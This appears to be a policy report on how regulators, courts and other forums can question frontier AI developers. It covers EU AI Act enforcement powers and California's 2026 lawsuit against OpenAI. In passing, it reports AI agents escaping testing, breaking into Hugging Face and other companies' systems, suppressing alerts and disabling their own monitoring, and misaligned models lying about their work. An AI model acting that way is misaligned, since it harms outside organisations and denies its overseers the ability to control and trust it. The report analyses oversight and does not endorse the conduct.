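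A large developer can be fined for failing to report an incident if the attorney general finds out and wins in court. The reporting rules impose no consequences for the incident itself, so an official who reads an alarming report would need some other legal power to make the company stop using the model.

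## What can a regulator require a company to explain?

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. It can question a company about its incident report and take a dangerous model off the market. California's Office of Emergency Services has no express power to do either.

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on frontier AI developers since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. When officials wanted to examine models earlier that year, they had to negotiate. They found Anthropic harder to deal with than OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

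### From a letter to a recall

The Act gives most of these powers to the Commission, which uses them through the AI Office. The powers increase in severity, but the Commission can skip steps.

| Step | Article | When the Commission can use it | What it means for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for documents or information | 91 | It needs them to assess whether the company complies with the Act | It must reply by a deadline |
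| Structured dialogue | 91, 92, 93 | Before it requests information, access or measures, if it wishes | It can explain itself and offer commitments |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | It must give access to the model |
| Demand for measures | 93 | Where necessary and appropriate; for risk reduction, after an evaluation raises serious concern | It must comply with its duties or reduce the risk |
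| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Where necessary and appropriate | It must limit or end the model's availability in the EU |
| Fine | 101 | The company, deliberately or carelessly, broke the Act, answered badly, refused access or ignored a demand | It pays up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as a major cyberattack or a loss of control.

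The first step, set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*, lets officials ask for the documents that the Act already makes companies keep, and for "any additional information" they need to assess compliance. The Office could therefore ask a company why it judged a risk acceptable, who made the decision and what evidence they had. In the signalling case, that would be enough to obtain the engineer's memo, if the members knew to ask for such warnings.

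But the company replies in writing, and its lawyers may reply for it. None of these articles expressly lets the Commission summon a particular engineer. The Office will probably learn less from a reply that lawyers spent weeks drafting than from an afternoon of live questions, although it can write again.

Officials can demand much more through an evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedures, allows them to demand a model's source code, its weights, the computers that run it and all the access employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what they are testing. METR and Redwood had no such rights when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

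The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to experts it thinks are unsuitable. These safeguards are sensible but may exclude some of the people who know most. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, for example, is one of 60 members of the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, from which officials can appoint evaluators directly. Before choosing Wijk to examine an OpenAI model, they would have to consider METR's recent agreement with OpenAI.

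If an evaluation goes badly, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue before it orders anything. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the company can then offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. As with a safety framework, the company writes the commitments itself, but once they are binding it can no longer change them on its own.

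Officials can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if they have initial evidence of a breach and see an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

Before fining a company, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. Under the Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

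### Simple requests and binding decisions

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission titled its first letters "Simple request for information". EU competition law and the Digital Services Act use the same term. Under those laws, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. To compel a reply, the Commission adopts a formal decision, and it can then also fine the company for not replying.

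The AI Act does not make this distinction for information. Article 91 obliges a company to supply whatever the Commission requests, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that doesn't. On a plain reading, even a simple request is compulsory, but the Commission seems willing to give companies a second chance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores both. To get access to a model, however, the Commission must issue a formal decision that specifies the technical means, conditions and deadline.

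The Commission can also fine a company for an answer that is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading". The penalty for incomplete answers may be the most useful, because outsiders struggle to detect omissions in model cards. Suppose officials ask for every case in which a model evaded monitoring, and the company describes five but leaves out a sixth. Although everything it wrote is true, the company risks the same maximum fine as for breaking one of the Act's main safety rules, which would be €900 million for a company with €30 billion in annual sales. California can fine a company at most $1 million for failing to report an incident.

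A company that gives a vague answer in an informal conversation probably does not run this risk. Yet the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough. It has a reasonable case, since engineers may speak more freely and officials can clear up misunderstandings quickly. But the Office may learn much of what it knows through conversations in which companies face no clear penalty for leaving things out.

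### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests in the last full week of August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Press reports that mention October refer to questions about specific incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

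More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the August requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv reports that there were two sets of questions, and that the set on copyright went to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

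The other set concerned safety. Virkkunen confirmed that it had gone to some developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them. Officials wanted to know:

- how the companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Two of these questions are about matters that companies otherwise settle privately with the evaluators they invite. A company that gives an evaluator three days and a standard customer account now has to tell a regulator this when asked.

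Some developers received no request. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had still not said by mid-September whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had just broken into other organisations' systems, may therefore have faced only informal questions for several weeks.

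Every request must contain a deadline, but the Commission has not published these deadlines. A company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, under the procedural rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

### Why the companies' own accounts were not enough

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, EU officials said both Anthropic and OpenAI had briefed them before making their incidents public. The officials also said they might "follow up more formally".

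According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

The Commission has not said publicly what the documents lacked, but its questions give a good indication. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

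A company can write a long and honest account of one incident without answering any of these questions. OpenAI's public report in August was about the Hugging Face attack, so the company had no particular reason to list every other case in it or to search for European victims. The Office wanted to judge the company's conduct over time, so it needed facts that the company had not volunteered.

A state office that only receives reports would struggle to ask the same things. The number of reports California gets from a company shows how often the company thought it had to report, but its agents could have escaped far more often. The AI Office can ask the company directly how many times its agents escaped, and can fine it if the answer is wrong.

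OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission was still "assessing the replies", according to The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because both happened during testing. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of OpenAI's unreleased research model.

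The AI Act's text gives the companies a strong argument that it does not cover models they have not put on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 applies the Act to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. The same article excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In the Act's preamble, legislators added that the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The legislators wanted to leave research alone, and a company could fairly say it had relied on their words.

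Virkkunen, by contrast, said on 9 October that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Next Web reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Act supports this view too. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, so at least one duty can begin before release. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but this is weaker support. The Act defines such tests as planned trials outside a laboratory, and although an agent did get into Hugging Face's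 real servers, OpenAI had planned for its agents to stay inside the laboratory.

The duties could apply to each model separately or to the company's work as a whole. If they apply to each model, OpenAI's research model stays outside the Act unless OpenAI releases it. If a company that sells advanced models in Europe must manage the risks of all its development work, the attack is evidence that OpenAI did not do so. The second reading makes more sense as safety policy, since a model can escape or be stolen long before its release, but the first is probably closer to the ordinary meaning of Article 2. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining agents, if OpenAI was already selling it in the EU in July.

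The territorial limit is harder to get around. A developer that sold no models in the EU would fall outside these rules even if its agents hacked a hospital in Lyon. The hospital could rely on laws against hacking, but the AI Office could not use the Act to make the developer explain how it had tested the model. The case is less certain for a company that sells some models in the EU and withholds others. The Office can question it about the models on sale, and perhaps about security practices that apply to all its models.

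This dispute matters less when the Office asks questions than when the Commission imposes penalties. Officials can hardly decide whether the exemption applies until they know which models took part and what the company was using them for. The companies could have challenged the requests, but they answered. If the Commission fines one of them over the incidents themselves, that company would have good reason to take the argument to the Court of Justice.

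### Who reads the replies?

According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff earlier in 2026, just over 40 of them in its safety unit. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable legal powers, has more than twice that many technical staff.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, which is a slow timeline given that the most capable models change every few months.

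A large part of the problem is reading what a company hands over. The Office could demand far more material than the investigators at OpenAI had, but it would then need its own computing budget and a model it trusted to read that material. Otherwise it could miss something important even in a complete and truthful answer.

The Office has help from the Scientific Panel and from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Panel held a special meeting in October on loss-of-control incidents, and its members can ask the Commission to request information they need. Most of them have academic jobs, however, so they cannot replace full-time investigators. ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen.

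In November, Pour Demain and two other groups, joined by several researchers and members of the European Parliament, sent an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, Uuk reports. They want the EU to be able to check these claims itself, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored on tests. This seems right, because the threat of a fine deters a company from giving a false answer only if it thinks someone might find out.

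### An exchange behind closed doors

The committee in the signalling case questioned the minister in public, whereas the AI Office questions companies by confidential letter. Outsiders have not seen the full questions or the replies, and they know about the exchange mainly from speeches, spokespeople and leaks.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, as it is for incident reports, but it also hides the regulator's performance. If the Office asked a weak question, or accepted an evasive answer because it was short of staff, a journalist or a member of the European Parliament would struggle to find out.

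Outsiders can send information to the Office through the channels it has opened for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a complaint from one of those companies leads to formal proceedings, the company has a right to comment before the Commission closes the proceedings. The procedural rules don't give an equivalent right to members of the public, or to a victim such as Hugging Face unless it also builds on the developer's model.

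### The five questions for the AI Office

The Office chooses the questions and can follow up on the answers, so its requests qualify as external interrogation. The main restriction is that its questions must help it assess compliance with the Act. It could ask how OpenAI assessed the risk of an escape, but probably not why OpenAI thinks it wise to build such models.

The Office's legal powers give it better access to evidence than any invited evaluator or any auditor under the Illinois law. But in early December the Commission said that, in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic, it had "only sent requests for information". It was still relying on what the companies had written about those incidents and had not used its power to examine their models.

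A company must reply to the Office and must give reasons if the Office asks for them. Nobody yet knows how good those reasons have to be. "We considered the risk and judged it acceptable" is arguably a complete answer, and the Office would have to send a second letter to find out why the company reached that judgment.

Companies cannot veto publication. In formal proceedings, they must justify each claim of confidentiality if the Commission asks. The Commission can override a claim, after giving the company a week to object, if it thinks the public interest outweighs it. The Commission is freer to publish than METR was at OpenAI or Anthropic, but by early December it had not published a judgement on either company's explanation.

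The Commission can impose measures that companies would not adopt voluntarily, including a recall. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said a recall was possible in "extreme cases". On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January.

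## What happens when a company's explanation is not accepted?

In early December 2026 the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers about the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already rejected the company's explanation and sued it on 16 November. He has to persuade a judge to punish OpenAI, and until a judge rules, his account of the company's conduct is an allegation.

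### What outsiders can do to a company

Published criticism is the mildest consequence, and it requires no one's permission. Such criticism led Anthropic to change a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 within days, but the company could have ignored it.

Customers can hurt a company more by canceling contracts, but they act in their own interests, which may not favor safety. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic stood to lose business for keeping a restriction on its models. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

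California and the EU can both fine frontier developers under their new AI laws, but neither had announced such a fine by early December. Several governments are also suing OpenAI over harm to users. Florida sued first, in June, and is seeking damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). The state also named Sam Altman personally as a defendant. British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

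An authority can also restrict a product. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and brought it back about a month later, after adding privacy controls and an age check. The regulator could act because it already had a privacy law to enforce, whereas hardly any government then had a law on AI safety. Some campaigners now want courts to go much further. On 12 November 2026 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports.

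### The agreement of October 2025

Bonta had bargained with OpenAI a year before he sued it. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Bonta, as California's attorney general, supervises charitable assets. When the company wanted to restructure so that it could raise money more easily, it needed him and his counterpart in Delaware not to object.

They settled the terms in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became OpenAI Group PBC. The directors of the business had to consider the company's mission, and not its shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues. A safety committee of the non-profit's board could stop a model's release.

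Officials had a rare chance to set conditions before anything had gone wrong, because OpenAI wanted something from them. But the agreement left the most important judgements to a committee inside the company, and the power to stop a release does little about an agent that escapes during testing.

California Attorney General Bonta has now sued both organisations. However, the claims on the first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breaking the 2025 agreement.

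### From a letter to a lawsuit

Fifteen attorneys general from other states, including Alabama, Florida, Texas and Pennsylvania, responded to the attack on Hugging Face by writing to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that the company preserve all documents, data and communications that might be relevant, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe.

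The demand to preserve evidence has more force than a letter usually does. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it has reason to expect a lawsuit, and this letter gave OpenAI such a reason. The demand to stop testing was only a request. It may also have been unwise, since a company that stops testing its models' hacking skills will know less about how dangerous those models are.

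Pennsylvania's announcement also says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI had only been testing it. People without access to the evidence easily make mistakes like this, and a company can then correct the mistake instead of answering the accusation.

Alabama used a stronger tool, a subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents or testimony. Its attorney general announced the subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The attorney general defined the subject broadly, to include any incident in July in which an OpenAI model or agent gained unauthorised access to any computer, network, account or database. The researchers from METR and Redwood had agreed to stop at 13 July, a date OpenAI chose, but Alabama's definition runs to the end of the month and appears to cover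 the later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems.

California announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the investigation as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models. That same week, OpenAI had paused training its most capable models, and it did not need anyone's permission to resume. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and that it ended on 1 October.

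Bonta says OpenAI then obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI handed over only some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. He also alleges it refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

If he is right, a state with legal powers got much less than the three researchers whom OpenAI had invited to read its agents' transcripts and interview its staff. The difference makes some sense, because OpenAI wanted the researchers' help and had limited their questions beforehand, whereas Bonta could use any document against it in court. Also, if a company resists a subpoena, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce it, and the company can argue that the demand is too broad.

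OpenAI disputes this overall account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that it had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company used the same word in June, when several other states subpoenaed it about the safety of ChatGPT's users. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving his subpoena, so OpenAI may argue that he did not give it enough time.

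### What California has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that this was fraudulent because the company removed safeguards during testing, used an environment with known kinds of weakness, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that it failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

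OpenAI named a vaguer document as its SB 53 framework in May, but Bonta can still rely on the Preparedness Framework because any public statement can mislead people. Vague language also protects a company less than it does under SB 53, because the court asks whether the statement was likely to deceive the public, not whether the company broke a precise term. OpenAI could reply that nobody relies on a word like "robust", and courts excuse some general boasting.

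The public-nuisance claim is more ambitious. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. A traditional case is a factory polluting a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who uses an internet-connected computer. In the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments".

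OpenAI can reasonably answer that the harm was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, which is serious but hardly comparable to a poisoned river. Bonta therefore needs to show a continuing danger. He cites later incidents, including OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Judges have also disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to a manufacturer of opioid painkillers in 2021, but a federal judge in San Francisco applied it to the pharmacy chain Walgreens a year later.

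Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations.

The court has not yet made any findings. Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning he thinks they are true but has not yet proved them. Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaviour. These are relevant to whether a danger remains, but they do not answer the charge that OpenAI's earlier assurances were false.

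### Eighty incidents and twenty-seven

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports.

Subtracting one number from the other gives at least 53 undisclosed incidents, about two-thirds of the total. But the subtraction is valid only if both numbers count the same thing, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

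Bonta's introduction to the complaint does not define what counts as losing control. An agent that breaks into a hospital's records has clearly escaped its developer's control, but one that opens a forbidden website for a second might also count if OpenAI gave the investigators a broad list.

The 27 may belong to a different category from the 80. The Stochastic Parrot's *California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, notes that NOTUS described the 27 as public admissions about misaligned models. A misaligned model might lie about its work without any loss of control. The label OpenAI used in September, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, was even broader. If ten of the 27 involved deception but no loss of control, then only 17 of the 80 had been made public, and the gap would be wider than it looks.

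The gap could also be much narrower. A single public report can describe several incidents, and if OpenAI's 27 disclosures covered three each on average, they could account for all 80. Such counts can also vary widely. For the attack on Hugging Face, The Stochastic Parrot found news outlets giving the number of agents involved as anything from two to about 700, partly because some counted models and others counted copies of them. OpenAI might also have discovered some incidents after its latest public report.

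The gap is evidence of a weakness in voluntary disclosure, but it does not prove that OpenAI hid 53 incidents. Anyone who had read all of OpenAI's public reports would have known how often it chose to publish, but not how often its agents had escaped. OpenAI could supply a total when a state official asked. If most of the missing cases were trivial, leaving them out was sensible, but the public had to trust OpenAI's judgement about which were trivial.

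Bonta says he has a number but not a full list, so he can't tell how many of the 80 were serious. To settle the matter, someone would have to match each public disclosure to an entry on OpenAI's internal list. A judge could order the company to produce that list during the case.

### What would the penalties cost?

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A frontier developer with annual revenue of $30 billion would earn that in about 18 minutes. Even for the smallest developer that SB 53 can fine, the maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

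The $2,500 per violation that Bonta seeks looks even smaller. He has sued two defendants, so one violation by both would cost them $5,000. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The table multiplies $5,000 by figures from the case and by one hypothetical figure, a million customers who saw a misleading promise.

| What counts as a violation | Number | Total penalty | Time to earn it |
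|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss-of-control incident | 80 | $400,000 | 7 minutes |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million | 1 hour |
| Each hostile action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million | 26 hours |
| Each misled customer | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | 61 days |

The first three rows probably count violations the wrong way, because the law penalises business practices and an agent's keystroke is not one. A court would more likely count misleading statements or the people they reached, and either number can be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties under this law and a related one on advertising against Johnson & Johnson, for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication.

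OpenAI could also face a penalty of that size, but our imaginary developer would still earn that much in less than four days. The EU's maximum fine for such a company would be about three times as large.

### Why an order may matter more

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys one is in contempt of court, and a judge can impose further penalties. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but it can't lawfully pay to ignore an injunction.

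An injunction can also cost far more than a penalty. Suppose the same developer spends $10 billion a year on computing, half of it on training and testing, and a judge requires close monitoring of all that work. If monitoring added 20% to the cost of the work, as OpenAI estimated for its own stricter monitoring, the order would cost $1 billion a year, 2,500 times the penalty for 80 incidents. If the judge also barred certain tests until the monitoring was ready, the company could fall months behind its competitors, which would probably matter more to it than the money.

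In *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a lawyer writing as theinnovationattorney similarly argues that if the states' inquiries into ChatGPT led to an order changing how it verifies ages or responds to people in distress, the order would affect the product that investors might value at up to $1 trillion. The lawyer adds that demands for two years of internal documents would let state investigators see how the company makes its decisions.

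A judge would still have to write a good order. If it required only "adequate safeguards", OpenAI and California could argue about what that meant, just as OpenAI and the Midas Project argued about the Preparedness Framework. If it listed exact technical measures, some would be out of date within a year, and judges have no particular expertise in choosing them. The court could appoint an independent monitor to check compliance and recommend changes. Unlike METR, that monitor would have a right to stay that the company could not withdraw.

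### The limits of suing

Lawsuits are slow compared with AI development. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 and waited six years for the appeals court's decision, while OpenAI shelved one version of Astra and released the next within about two months. By the time a court decides whether OpenAI tested its 2026 models safely, the company may have retired them all. A judge can order temporary measures earlier, but usually only if the state shows that it is likely to win.

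Many cases settle before a decision. The company pays, promises to change and admits nothing, and the public never learns whether the accusations were true. OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public and might pay a lot to avoid a trial. A settlement can include enforceable promises about monitoring and may protect people years before a judgment would. But Bonta could get every change he wants in OpenAI's future conduct without the company explaining why it missed the warning signs.

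Litigation also affects what people are willing to say. In a court case, the state's lawyers can question an OpenAI engineer under oath and follow up on each answer, which the EU's letters don't allow. They could ask who saw the first signs of the escape and what that person did next, much as the committee in the signalling case asked about the memo. But the engineer will have prepared with the company's lawyers, who also decide what the company concedes in writing. These lawyers may advise the company to admit only what the state can prove and to keep their legal advice confidential.

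The same caution could spread to public reports. Bonta quotes OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its October account of disabled monitoring and a later research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise. This is fair, since admitting a failure shouldn't give a company immunity. But executives at other companies will notice that OpenAI published more about its failures than the law required and that California used those disclosures in a lawsuit.

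Pusateri's complaint that California is singling out OpenAI has some merit. Anthropic's models also broke into other companies' systems, and Meta disclosed a breakout, but Bonta sued only OpenAI. An attorney general with limited staff can't sue every developer at once, and there are good reasons to start with OpenAI, including the scale of the attack and the alleged refusal to cooperate. Saying that everyone does it is also a weak defence. Still, most state attorneys general are elected, and a famous defendant attracts more attention. A developer that had just as many escapes but kept quiet about them would be less likely to be sued, though it might deserve it more.

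Private lawsuits can correct some of this, because the groups that sued five companies at once did not have to wait for an attorney general. But private plaintiffs cannot subpoena a company before they sue, so they must start with whatever is already public.

### The five questions for lawsuits

The state chooses the questions and can put them to witnesses in person at trial. The questions must be relevant to the legal claims, much as the AI Office's questions must be relevant to compliance.

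A court formally has as much power to obtain evidence as the AI Office, but in practice OpenAI keeps control of its records until a judge orders it to hand them over, and it can contest each demand. According to Bonta, two months of investigation produced a total and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI must respond to the lawsuit or risk losing by default, and its witnesses must answer proper questions. But it can formally respond by denying the claims, and it can settle before anyone has to justify the decisions that led to the attack.

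Bonta published his accusations without OpenAI's consent, and a court's judgment would normally be public too. But the public may not see the evidence, because companies often persuade judges to seal documents containing trade secrets or security details.

A court can impose heavier consequences than anyone else in California, including some that OpenAI would never accept voluntarily. As of early December, no court had imposed any, and OpenAI was deciding for itself how to test its next models.

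## How should an answerability relationship be designed?

California's attorney general could demand answers from OpenAI but says he got few. The researchers from METR and Redwood had many of their questions answered, but not about the company's own decisions. A better arrangement would combine the researchers' expertise with the attorney general's power to demand answers, and would begin well before any lawsuit.

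### Five kinds of forum

Bovens sorts forums into five kinds. He was writing about public bodies, so the fit with companies is loose in places.

Political forums include elected representatives, parties, voters and the media. A legislative committee has the best claim to speak for the public, and in the United States it can subpoena executives. But members of House committees usually get only five minutes each to question a witness, so an executive can use up most members' time by answering slowly.

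Bovens calls legal accountability, such as answering to a court, the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed legal standards. Few such standards exist yet for frontier AI, which is partly why California is suing OpenAI under nuisance and unfair competition laws.

Administrative forums are auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen and supervisory agencies such as the EU's AI Office. They can hire specialists and question the same company for years.

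Professional forums are associations and tribunals in which peers enforce a code. A medical tribunal can establish what one surgeon did wrong and end that surgeon's career by revoking their licence. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so no tribunal could do the same to an AI engineer. A tribunal that judges individuals would also struggle with a decision that forty people helped make.

Social forums are interest groups, charities and customers. Bovens leaves open whether they hold anyone to account, since they often cannot judge or penalise. But they seem to matter in one of his examples. School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain publish their reports online, and although few parents appear to act on them, head teachers increasingly feel obliged to explain themselves in public.

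Bovens does not rank the five kinds, so this comparison is only a rough one.

| Forum | Example in frontier AI | Expertise | Independence | Legitimacy | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | A legislative committee | Low unless it hires specialists | Exposed to lobbying and party interests | High, because voters elect it | Often strong, but rarely used for long |
| Legal | The court hearing California's case | Comes from each side's experts | High | High, within the legal claims | Strong but slow |
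| Administrative | The EU's AI Office | Can be high with enough staff | Depends on funding and appointments | Indirect, through legislation | As strong as the law makes it |
| Professional | None with formal powers | High | Doubtful in a small field | Low outside the profession | Only over members |
| Social | The Midas Project | Varies | Usually high, but depends on donors | Partial, because nobody elected it | None |

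An administrative body is the best choice to question developers. It can build expertise that a committee or court cannot, and legislators can give it whatever powers it needs. Its weak point is legitimacy, since few voters could name the person who runs it. The legislature must therefore be able to question it, and companies must be able to challenge its decisions in court.

### Who speaks for the people affected?

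An agency that deals mostly with companies will mostly hear their views. After an accident, it can at least identify the victims. The agency could let victims submit questions, then either put each question to the developer or explain in writing why it had declined.

Most people affected by frontier AI face a risk or changes to their work, rather than harm from a particular accident. They belong to no organisation that represents them on the subject. Campaign groups speak for some of them, but a group that wants AI development to stop will ask different questions from patients who hope for new medicines, and neither can claim to represent the whole public.

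California's electricity regulation offers a useful model. When a utility asks the state's utilities commission for permission to raise prices, the Public Advocates Office argues the customers' side. It employs its own engineers and economists and can compel utilities to hand over information. An AI advocate could do the same for the public before an AI regulator, and object publicly if the regulator accepted a bad answer. The advocate would still have to guess what the public wanted. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could help it set priorities, although whoever briefs such a panel has a lot of influence over it.

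### When expecting questions makes people think

People who expect questions may prepare by thinking harder or by covering themselves.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychologists' experiments on which of these happens. In a typical experiment, people judge something such as a defendant's guilt. The researchers tell some of them beforehand that they will have to justify their judgement to another person, and compare their reasoning with that of people who expect to stay anonymous.

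Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people reason most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people reached a decision than in getting the result it wanted.

The explanation is largely about effort. People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it, and people who have already committed to a position look for arguments to defend it. People who can do neither have to imagine what a critic might say.

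These conditions are hard to meet. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on intelligence agencies, cites experiments in which accountability improved people's probability estimates and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments, it made them defend wasteful spending they had already made, fall for plausible but bad reasoning, or avoid risks indiscriminately.

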